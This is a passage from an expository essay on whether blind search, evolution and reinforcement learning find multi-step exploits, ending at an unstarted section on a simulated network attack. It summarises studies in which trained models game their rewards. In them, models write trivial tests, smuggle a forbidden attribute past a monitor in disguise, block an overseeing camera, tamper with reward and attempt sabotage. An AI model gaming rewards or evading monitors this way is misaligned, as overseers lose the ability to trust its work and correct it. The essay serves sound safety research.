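Choosing this rate requires knowing the width of the gap in advance. Heavy-tailed mutation avoids this by drawing a new rate for every trial. In *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, Doerr (2021) describes a version that uses the rate α/n, where α is a whole number from 1 to n/2 drawn with probability proportional to α^(−β). Low rates are the most common, but high ones occur often enough to be useful.

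The table compares expected waits at the edge of the gap for 100 bits, with β = 1.5. The last column shows crossover in the most favorable case.

| Missing bits | Rate 1/n | Rate k/n | Heavy-tailed rate | Crossover of two ideal parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 × 10^4 | 1.8 × 10^4 | 3.2 × 10^4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^6 | 7.1 × 10^5 | 1.7 × 10^6 | 64 |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^10 | 4.2 × 10^8 | 1.8 × 10^9 | 1,024 |
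| 10 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^6 |

With ten missing bits, heavy-tailed mutation is about 200,000 times faster than the standard rate and only about nine times slower than the best rate. It still takes almost 40 years at a million trials per second.

### Crossover and restarts

Crossover can make the probability of the final jump independent of the string's length. Suppose two parent strings at the edge of the gap have their *k* zeros in different places. They differ in 2k positions, and in each of these one parent has a one. If the child takes each bit from either parent at random, it gets all 2k ones with probability (1/2)^(2k), or one in 4^k. For ten missing bits, that is about one in a million.

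Two such parents are hard to get because a population at the edge tends to fill up with copies and close relatives of one string, which lack the same bits. Jansen and Wegener proved in 2002 that crossover speeds up the search on Jump, but only if the algorithm uses crossover extremely rarely. For a standard algorithm that uses crossover at a realistic rate, the best proven bound grows as n^(k−1), which saves only a factor of n.

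Better bounds need small changes to the algorithm. To prove a tight runtime bound for Jump, Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) had each pair of parents produce several children and let only the best one compete for a place in the population. They proved that a constant fraction of crossovers then involves parents with no missing bits in common. The jump itself takes time proportional to 4^k divided by the probability of using crossover.

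In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026), the algorithm regularly picks the two most different strings in the population as parents. With a large enough population, the expected time is then at most proportional to k × 4^k × n × log n. Opris and Antipov found that crossover can help preserve diversity, contrary to a common belief that it does nothing for diversity or even reduces it. Mutation occasionally produces a pair of strings that are further apart than any before, and crossover creates more pairs at the same distance, so the population is less likely to lose its progress.

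Crossover can also help an algorithm that keeps only one parent. The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm makes several heavily mutated copies of its string and crosses the best of them with the original. Antipov, Doerr and Karavaev showed in 2022 that this roughly halves the exponent on Jump, from *k* to (k + 1)/2. *Asymptotical Analysis of the $(1+(\lambda,\lambda))$ GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) tightens the bounds and extends them to a wider range of settings.

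These results depend on a feature of Jump that many exploits lack. Every bit improves the score during the climb, so the population already contains each bit that any one string is missing, and crossover only has to combine them. If no part of an exploit is useful alone, selection does not collect the parts, and two parents are unlikely to have complementary halves.

Restarting from a new random string does not help on Jump. The strings with *k* zeros surround the best string, so practically every new run ends at the same distance from it. Restarts help when there are several peaks and some starting points lead uphill to the highest. If one run in 20 reaches the highest peak, an algorithm that restarts whenever it is stuck needs 20 runs on average, however wide or deep the valleys between the peaks are.

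### Rewarding difference instead of score

Novelty search ignores the score and keeps variants that behave differently from earlier ones. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it by evolving small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Novelty search rewarded networks whose robots ended up far from where earlier robots had stopped. In the comparison runs, networks instead scored higher the closer their robots ended up to the goal. The maze was deceptive, meaning that the places closest to the goal in a straight line were dead ends and the real route first led away from the goal.

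On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the goal in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. Evolution that rewarded getting closer to the goal succeeded in three of 40 runs, no better than selecting networks at random, which succeeded in four.

Novelty search rewards intermediate steps for being different. A robot that gets around a new corner is rewarded even if it ends up further from the goal. This works in a maze because there are few distinct places to end up, and reaching one makes the next easier to reach. Lehman and Stanley measured behavior by the robot's final position, which suits a maze. With a poorly chosen measure, the search may keep finding new behaviors that bring it no closer to a solution.

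Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with the score. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts variants into cells by their behavior and keeps the best one in each cell. In the earlier two-part design, Ab scores 0.99 and ab scores 1.00. If Ab behaves differently enough to have its own cell, the algorithm keeps it despite its lower score, and AB is then only one change away. The search can therefore cross the valley if the intermediates differ in behavior and there are not too many cells to fill.

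### When the score contains no information

The needle function gives one string a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0, like a combination lock that responds only to the full code. No black-box algorithm, meaning one that learns only from scores, can beat exhaustive search on this function. All the algorithms above are black-box algorithms.

To prove this, suppose someone hides the needle at random among the 2^n strings. Until the algorithm finds it, every trial returns 0, so the results don't help it choose which new string to try next. Its order of trials might as well be a list written in advance. The needle is equally likely to be at any position on that list, so an algorithm that never repeats a string needs (2^n + 1)/2 trials on average, and one that repeats strings needs more. For 100 bits, the average is about 6 × 10^29 trials, which would take 20 million billion years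 at a million trials per second.

The (1+1) EA takes about 1.58 × 2^n trials on the needle function, roughly three times as many as going through a list, because it often repeats strings. Novelty search has no advantage either if behavior means how the lock responds, since all wrong codes get the same response.

A misleading score can be worse than one that contains no information. On a trap function, the score rises with the number of ones, but the best string is all zeros. The (1+1) EA climbs to all ones and then has to flip every bit at once, which takes n^n trials. For 20 bits that is about 10^26 trials, though there are only about a million possible strings. Heavy-tailed mutation limits how many trials are needed. Doerr's upper bound for it, which holds on any function, is proportional to n^β × 2^n, not far above the 2^n trials of exhaustive search.

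A planner is subject to the same limit if the score is its only source of information, but it can do much better if it knows something about the problem that the score doesn't reveal. Suppose a planner knows that it faces a Jump function with 100 bits and a gap of ten, but not the right value of each bit. It can try one random string and then flip each bit of that string separately. The string is almost certainly far from the gap, so each flip raises the score if the bit was wrong and lowers it if the bit was right. After 101 trials, the planner knows the right value of every bit and can jump straight to the best string, while the (1+1) EA would need about 10^20 trials.

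But a trap function can return exactly the same 101 scores, and there the planner's jump would take it to the string furthest from the best one. The planner's success on Jump depends on knowing that the slope continues past the gap, which it has to learn from something other than the scores, such as the program's source code or experience with similar problems.

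## Does training by gradient descent or reinforcement learning find exploits that need several steps?

Reinforcement learning can find an exploit that takes many actions if the agent sometimes completes the whole sequence by chance. If it never does, training has nothing to reinforce. Most of the difficulty is therefore in reaching the first success, and a language model's prior knowledge can make that success much more likely.

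### Gradient training as local search

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. Gradient training estimates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the score, then moves them all slightly in the direction that improves the score fastest. Each step therefore combines information about billions of directions, whereas the (1+1) EA tests one random variant at a time. Gradient training is still blind local search, because it uses only the slope at the current parameters, and a better policy on the far side of a valley doesn't affect that slope.

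Valleys may block large networks less often than small ones. At a local peak, the score curves downward in every direction. If a network had 100 independent directions, each equally likely to curve up or down, only about one in 10^30 of the points where the slope is zero would be a peak. Nearly all the others would be saddle points, where the score falls in some directions and rises in others, so the search could continue in a direction that rises. Real networks have far more directions, but these are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates why peaks might be rare.

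In experiments published in 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues independently found that a curved path of low error often connects two separately trained image classifiers, even though the error rises sharply on the straight line between them.

This evidence has limited bearing on exploits. Both ends of such a path are networks that already do the same task well, and the researchers knew both when they looked for the path. A search for an exploit starts from a network that lacks the exploit and has to improve at every step. Having few peaks also doesn't help the search cross a plateau, where the score is flat in every direction.

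Training can also get stuck on very simple tasks. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves this for models that solve a problem in several steps and earn a reward only for the right final answer. A wrong chain of steps sometimes produces the right answer by luck. If the starting model is poor, training can reinforce these chains instead of the correct one and settle on a bad solution. Starting from a better model avoids this.

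### Credit assignment and the first success

Gradient methods for reinforcement learning let the agent play and then make the actions of well-rewarded episodes more likely. In the simplest version, the parameters change after each episode in proportion to

R × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here *R* is the episode's total reward, π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises the quantity after it fastest. The sum runs over all actions in the episode. Every action's term is multiplied by the same *R*, so an opening move that earned no reward gets as much credit as the move that collected it. Some actions will have been irrelevant, but their effects tend to cancel out over many successful episodes.

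A combination lock shows how much learning depends on the first success. Suppose an agent must move left or right 20 times. Only one sequence opens the lock, a wrong move ends the episode, and the only reward is one point for opening it. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) sequences, so an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. The table shows how the number of episodes before the first success changes with the probability of making the right move.

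| Probability of each right move | Average episodes per success |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,050,000 |
| 0.6 | 27,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 8 |

If the first successes raise the probability of each right move from 0.5 to 0.6, success becomes 38 times more frequent. Each improvement speeds up the next, so the success rate can rise suddenly after a long wait. In the table, an agent that starts out making the right move 80 per cent of the time needs about 90 episodes for its first success, compared with about a million for one that starts at 50 per cent.

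There is a shallow slope at a probability of 0.5, as there was for the agent in the corridor, but the algorithm has to estimate it from sampled episodes. If it samples 768 episodes per training step, a typical number for a small language model, it will sample a successful episode in about one of every 1,365 training steps. In all the others, it will estimate the slope as exactly zero.

GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the same limitation. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores 0.94 above the average and each failure scores 0.06 below, so training favors the success. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero, so training favors none of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at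 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model.

The lock becomes a valley if each right move costs 0.01 points. The full sequence still earns 0.80, while a wrong first move costs nothing. For an agent that makes the right move with the same probability *p* every time, the average score is

p^20 − 0.01 × (p + p² + … + p^20)

This falls until *p* reaches about 0.79, the bottom of the valley, and then rises. An agent that starts at 0.5 therefore learns to give up immediately, while one that starts at 0.8 learns to open the lock.

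The same combination is harder for evolution to find, because an organism does not try random new genes during its life the way the agent tries random moves.

### An exploit in two steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied whether training finds multi-step exploits in practice. *MONA* defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps that are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient". It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that gives each step no credit for later rewards.

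In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. A second, fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was mostly the share of these tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests and then a program that did little more than pass them.

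Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve its performance, but they believe it also affected what the model explored and learned. They trained on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and repeated each kind of training with ten random seeds.

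With ordinary training, the measured reward rose while performance on separate, high-quality tests remained poor. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When it had to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant. The model trained without credit for later rewards earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

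The transcripts suggest that ordinary training approached this exploit gradually. After 300 to 400 steps, the model still wrote sensible programs, but its tests were already narrower. On one problem about capitalizing words, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the other model also tested whole sentences. Narrower tests did not lower the test score, and they made a flawed program a little more likely to pass. So although the full exploit needs two actions, partial versions of it probably brought some reward.

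### A simple hack before a coordinated one

A second experiment provides more direct evidence of an intermediate payoff. A model assessed loan applications in two steps. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out one personal attribute, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that using the attribute increased the reward. After ordinary training, the model passed the attribute on in a disguised form that did not trigger a monitor looking for it.

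This seems to require coordination, because the disguise is useful only if the later step responds to it. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting that copy decide. Early in training, the copy did almost as well as the trained model. The early summaries worked because they exploited how the untrained model already made decisions, so only the first step had to change. Later in training, the trained model did much better than the untrained copy with the same summaries, which suggests that the two steps had adapted to each other.

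The order matters for the question of valleys because the coordinated hack did not have to appear all at once. A simpler version that needed one change was already rewarded, and training could then improve the summaries and the decisions together. The size of the later gap is weaker evidence, since the model trained without credit for later rewards ended with a similar gap and did not hack. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them. But the untrained copy did worse with the hacking model's later summaries than with its early ones, as one would expect if they had become harder for another model to use.

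One run of the same experiment shows how strongly the starting model affects exploration. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model would have earned more reward by mentioning the attribute openly. It still passed the information on in disguise. They think this happened because the model already tended not to mention the attribute before training, so it rarely tried the easier option that earned more reward.

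Training can fail to settle on a multi-step exploit even after the agents have carried it out successfully. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They often tried this, and their rewards jumped when it worked, but they always went back to ordinary bidding. The researchers attribute this to problems with the training setup, which had long episodes and two agents learning at once. Another possible reason is that an agent benefits from holding back only if the other does too, so the first to change may lose.

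### How far ahead the agent looks

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. Each box earns one point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both.

Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself. An agent that spends five extra moves on it and then delivers only one box scores 0.05 points less than one that delivers the box directly. Delivering the second box then adds nearly a full point. A policy that adds one part of the exploit at a time must therefore cross a shallow valley.

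Farquhar and colleagues mostly used value iteration here, which calculates the best moves from complete knowledge of the grid's rules. This removes the exploration problem and leaves only the optimization horizon, the number of future moves whose rewards count. The agent did not learn to block the camera with a horizon of one, but it did so increasingly often as the horizon grew. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer horizons.

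They also trained a neural network on the task by trial and error, without giving it the rules. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. Ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5 per cent of cases and to the intended behavior in 7.7 per cent. When the agent got no credit for later rewards, the exploit disappeared and the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. The agent found the exploit by exploring, but the grid has only 16 squares and an episode lasts up to 50 moves, so chance successes should be common. On a much larger grid, with an exploit that needed a longer sequence of moves, the same algorithm might never have completed the exploit.

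### What it costs to withhold credit

The alternative training method is called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action is likely to be:

score of an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

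The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer understands and approves of. Blocking the camera earns no approval, so training does not reinforce it even if the agent then delivers both boxes.

MONA works even when the agent discovers an exploit. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes tried the exploit under both kinds of training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. An occasional multi-step exploit therefore becomes a habit because training gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

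The method also fails to reward good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also cannot prevent an exploit that fits into one step, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. An agent may still find a longer exploit by chance if the exploit's first part looks good to the overseer.

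The protection fails if approval depends on what happens later. In one version of the loan task, the overseer let a fixed model finish each episode and used the resulting score as its approval. Disguised information in the summary then raised the approval, and the model learned to hack again. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible overseers, from one who asks only whether an action would help the overseer's own plan to one who plays out the whole episode and copies the reward, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

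Heath tested approval from a program that learns from examples what to approve, which is closer to what a developer could use. In the best version, the agent did not hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have had time to learn either behavior.

### Can training solve what the model never solves?

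Reinforcement learning needs a first success to learn from, so it matters whether it can solve tasks that the starting model almost always fails. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They often measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current training only makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved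 about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

A model with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which could explain such a result. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also found that the starting models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities.

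*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) explains why the range may even shrink. Learning to solve some problems interferes with solving others, and training concentrates on problems the model already solves often.

Others argue that these studies trained too briefly or on the wrong tasks. *ProRL* reports that prolonged training finds strategies that the starting model did not produce even in many attempts. But this is hard to establish with mathematics problems, because nobody knows exactly what was in a model's earlier training data.

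Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this problem by inventing a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 742 puzzles of one type and tested it on 100 others. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. It made no progress when training rewarded only complete solutions.

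Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. Performance improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with fewer than one complete solution in 10,000 attempts. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. By rewarding intermediate progress, partial credit had made it possible for the model to find complete solutions.

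The model may have succeeded occasionally during the long wait. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given the algorithm something to reinforce about every 13 steps. The original failures are also consistent with rare successes, because if none of 12,800 attempts succeeds, the average success rate is probably below one in 4,000 but not necessarily zero. Sun and colleagues show that training can take a model far beyond what it achieves in 128 attempts, but they don't show that a model can learn without any successes.

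Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a case in which the model never succeeded during training. The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, had to find the right path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten points each. They tried ordinary training and three methods that reward useful intermediate steps, improve credit assignment or encourage varied attempts. All four failed on this graph but worked on a smaller one that the model could already solve about 20 per cent of the time.

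Two of the methods estimate the value of a step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success. If no attempt ever succeeds, that estimate is zero for every step, so the reward contains no information even though it scores each step separately. Prakash and Buvanesh also had better-trained models complete the attempts, which produced nonzero rewards for 50 to 60 per cent of steps. The model still didn't learn the task and often ended up repeating the same characters, perhaps because steps that helped the better-trained models didn't help it.

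Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, each with five branches of five points, worked. The model learned to solve these first and then the larger ones, without any change to the algorithm. Other easy graphs didn't help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to look at two branches and then give an answer. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Both shortcuts earned full reward on the easy graphs but didn't work on the hard ones.

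The table summarizes the experiments in which the starting model always failed, including a study of maze puzzles, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025).

| Study | Task | Training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | New puzzle language | Reward for complete solutions only | Near zero |
| Sun and colleagues | New puzzle language | Partial credit, then complete solutions only | Nearly 100 per cent |
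| Sun and colleagues | Harder puzzles in the same language | Partial credit | Zero |
| Prakash and Buvanesh | Ten-branch graphs | Four methods, hard graphs only | Zero |
| Prakash and Buvanesh | Ten-branch graphs | Reward for correct paths, with five-branch graphs mixed in | Model solves the task |
| *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* | Mazes with two turns | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | About 10 per cent |

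In the maze study, a model that works with images and text failed on two-turn mazes even in 512 attempts, but it could already solve some very short mazes. Its improvement could therefore have come from gradually extending that ability.

Newer studies suggest that both sides are partly right. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model during training. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while its success rate with one attempt kept rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a model learned to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but it also lost the ability to solve others, which increasingly offset these gains. Training on the hardest problems widened the range of problems the model could solve, while training on problems it often solved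 could narrow that range.

Training can make rare successes common and sometimes solve tasks that the starting model fails hundreds of times in a row. In the controlled experiments, this happened after partial credit or easier tasks had brought the first successes within reach. None of these results shows a search crossing a wide plateau without help.

### Where the intermediate payoff comes from

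Developers who want a model to learn hard tasks now supply that help deliberately. *POPE* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution as a hint and lets it work out the rest. After practising this way, the model also gets better at the problem without the hint. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the same approach. On five problems, the success rate stayed near zero as the hint got longer, then jumped once the hint included the key idea.

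Other methods rely on a better-informed helper. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher adds a little guidance to problems the model never solves. *ExpRL* (2026) has a language model compare each attempt with a reference solution and give partial credit. These scores were noisy for unfinished attempts but broadly reflected the chance of eventual success.

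A sequence of easier tasks can replace the hints if the tasks share the right steps. Sun and colleagues compared two such sequences of about equal difficulty. Practice at recognizing patterns of colors led to nearly complete success on the target puzzles, which also involved patterns, but practice at treating the colors as numbers did not. The gaps in difficulty between tasks also matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that large gaps produce long periods of almost no reward, followed by a rapid rise.

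Nobody provides hints or reference solutions for an exploit the designer never thought of, but a training environment may contain an unintended sequence of easier exploits that leads to it. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) reported that language models rewarded for small exploits, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, sometimes went on to larger ones, including tampering with their own reward. The researchers had arranged the tasks in order of difficulty, much as Avida rewarded simpler functions that led to EQU. The experiment shows that models can progress through such a sequence, but it did not measure how often ordinary training environments contain one.

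Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, can make even that path unnecessary. The text includes descriptions of software flaws and of tricks that have worked on earlier tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents or instructions about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Because it had been given the tricks, it did not have to discover them by chance. A model can also work out an exploit by reasoning within a single episode, and training then only has to reinforce the result.

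Ordinary rewards can also make an exploit harder to find. *POPE* found that as a model learns to solve some easy problems, it becomes less able to solve other, hard ones. If the same happens with exploits, a sequence that the starting model would complete once in 100,000 attempts could become rarer as the model learns the intended task, and training may never sample it. Similarly, the populations in Ochs and Desai's model missed better combinations when an easier gain spread first.

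## What can a planner do that blind search cannot?

A planner can take a step that lowers the score, because it evaluates the step by the scores it predicts will follow. In the two-part design from earlier, blind local search rejects Ab because Ab scores 0.99, which is lower than ab's 1.00. A planner that looks two changes ahead values Ab at 1.10, the score of AB, so it accepts Ab.

Let V₀(x) be the score of a variant *x*, and let V_d(x), the value with *d* moves of lookahead, be the highest V_(d−1) among *x* and its neighbors. Blind local search uses only V₁, which for ab is its own score of 1.00, so it stays there. V₂ is 1.10 for ab, because AB is two changes away. In general, a planner that looks *d* moves ahead can cross any valley with up to *d* − 1 intermediates in a row, if its predictions are right. The poor intermediates occur only in its model, and it has to build only the finished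 design.

A planner with an accurate model of fitness could check all 499,500 pairs of changes at 1,000 sites in the model and then make only the best pair. A population has to carry out the same tests in real organisms. In the running example, a population of a million takes about 10^7 generations, or 10^13 births, to cross the valley. For most organisms, though, nobody has an accurate model of fitness.

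### Testing by dying and testing in thought

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they test their options. A Darwinian creature has a fixed design, and selection removes bad designs by killing their carriers. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries different actions and repeats the ones that bring a reward. This works as long as no early mistake is fatal. A Popperian creature first tries its actions in an inner model of its surroundings. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Dennett's fourth kind, the Gregorian creature, also thinks with tools made by others, above all language.

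The populations in Avida were Darwinian in this sense, and a reinforcement learning agent is Skinnerian. A language model that reasons before it acts is at least partly Popperian. It is also Gregorian, because its training text contains the results of people's trials.

Testing in thought helps most when failed attempts have serious consequences. A burglar who buys the same make of safe can practise at home, where failed attempts alert nobody, then use only the method that worked. But avoiding those consequences is only part of the benefit. If the burglar learned only that wrong codes don't open the practice safe, the real safe would still have as many codes to try, since no search can beat exhaustive search when the score contains no information. The burglar gains more by taking the practice safe apart and learning why it opens.

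### What lookahead costs

A planner that has *b* options at each move and looks *d* moves ahead has b^d sequences to consider. With ten options and 12 moves, that is 10^12 sequences, which would take about 12 days to check at a million per second. Adding a 13th move would raise the time to almost four months. Pure lookahead therefore faces the same kind of exponential growth as blind search, although a trial in a model usually takes much less time and effort than a real one.

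Subgoals greatly reduce the number of sequences to search. Given two positions on the way, after four and eight moves, the planner can solve three short problems instead of one long one. Each has 10^4 sequences, so the total is 3 × 10^4, which takes 0.03 seconds. With *k* segments of equal length, the number of sequences is k × b^(d/k).

| Segments | Moves in each | Sequences to check |
|---|---|---|
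| 1 | 12 | 10^12 |
| 2 | 6 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 600 |
| 12 | 1 | 120 |

The last row corresponds to the combination lock that clicks at every correct digit. A known subgoal serves the same purpose as an intermediate reward, because the planner can use it to confirm that part of the route is right even though the environment gives no reward for that part.

The saving depends on knowing the subgoals. Four moves can lead to 10,000 different positions. A planner that doesn't know which of them leads to the goal has to continue from all of them, which means checking 10^12 sequences over 12 moves. If it can narrow the positions to 100 after the first four moves, and again after the next four, it has to check only about two million sequences. But it may rule out the correct position. If it keeps that position 90 per cent of the time at each of the two stages, it will find the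 route 81 per cent of the time.

This knowledge may come from understanding how the thing works, from similar problems, or from someone else's account. A planner that knows the final position exactly can also work backward from it. If the moves are reversible, it can search six moves from each end and look for a position that appears in both searches, which again means trying about two million sequences. Burglars work backward when they ask what would have to be true for the door to be open, but they can't do this for a lock whose open state they cannot describe.

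### When the model is wrong

Prediction errors accumulate over a long plan. If a planner predicts each step correctly with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, a plan of *d* steps works with probability *q^d*.

| Correct predictions per step | 5 steps | 12 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 28 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 54 per cent | 19 per cent |
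| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 89 per cent | 72 per cent |

Considering more plans doesn't fix this and can make it worse, because the plan that looks best out of a million is often one whose outcome the model overestimates.

A planner can do much better if it checks the result of each step and retries the ones that fail. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a planner that never retries has about a 3 per cent chance of completing 32 steps. With retries, it completes them in about 36 step attempts on average. Retrying works only if the planner can tell which step failed and the failure neither ends the whole run nor does other lasting harm.

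A search without foresight can build a long sequence of actions by trial and error, one step at a time, when feedback reveals each correct step and mistakes do little harm. A long sequence of successful actions is therefore weak evidence of foresight by itself. We also need to know what feedback the agent got along the way.

### Evolution that has learned from its past

Blind search can do some of what a planner does if its mutations have a useful bias. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue that natural selection can produce such a bias, much as a neural network learns. Genes regulate one another, and mutations can strengthen or weaken these connections. If selection has repeatedly favored two traits together, it also favors connections that make them change together. A later mutation can then alter both at once.

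Suppose one in ten of the mutations that change the first part in the running example now also changes the second. The finished combination then arises directly, at a rate of 10^-8 per birth, and a successful one appears after about 1,000 generations instead of 10^7. Changing one part at a time would still mean crossing the valley, but these organisms often avoid it by changing both parts at once.

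Selection has, without foresight, built a regularity of past environments into the way organisms vary, which helps only if the new problem resembles the old ones. Much of the support for this idea comes from simulated gene networks, where researchers can repeat the same environments as often as they like. An exploit that combines parts no earlier environment rewarded together would be as hard to find as before.

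### Language models as a source of mutations

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which language models make the mutations. The models propose edits to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and a database keeps good and varied programs as starting points for more edits. Selection is as blind as in Avida, but the models' training on a great deal of code guides their edits. When a change in one place requires a matching change in another, as it often does, a model can make both in one edit.

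AlphaEvolve found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. The program that found the procedure came from 15 mutations, some of which changed several components together. Performance fell when DeepMind switched off the evolutionary loop or used only a small language model, so both selection and knowledgeable edits contributed. Sakana AI reported that its later system, ShinkaEvolve, found a record solution to a circle-packing problem after testing only about 150 programs.

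An earlier study, *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), comes closer to measuring how many steps such edits can cover at once. It put up to five bugs into a short working program and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of conventional random mutations fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and they never fixed all five. The success rate of a language model trained on code changes fell far less. Five bugs were five missing steps for random mutation but closer to one for the language model, because it had learned from its training data what such programs usually look like. That advantage should shrink for a program unlike anything in the training data.

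### Blind training that produces a planner

A search that cannot cross a fitness valley can still produce a planner that can. For example, natural selection has no foresight, but it produced people who can plan. This ability could have evolved without crossing a valley, because small improvements in planning presumably helped with many everyday problems.

Training on short tasks can also make an AI agent better at long ones. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and trains only on five-step tasks. It succeeds at 59 per cent of them, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. If training raises its accuracy to 99 per cent per step, its chance of completing a 32-step task rises from 3 to 72 per cent, although it was never rewarded for completing one. This assumes that the long task consists of the same kinds of steps as the short ones and that the agent can keep track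 of a longer plan.

A trained agent may therefore work out an exploit within a single episode even if training never sampled that exploit and so never reinforced it.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

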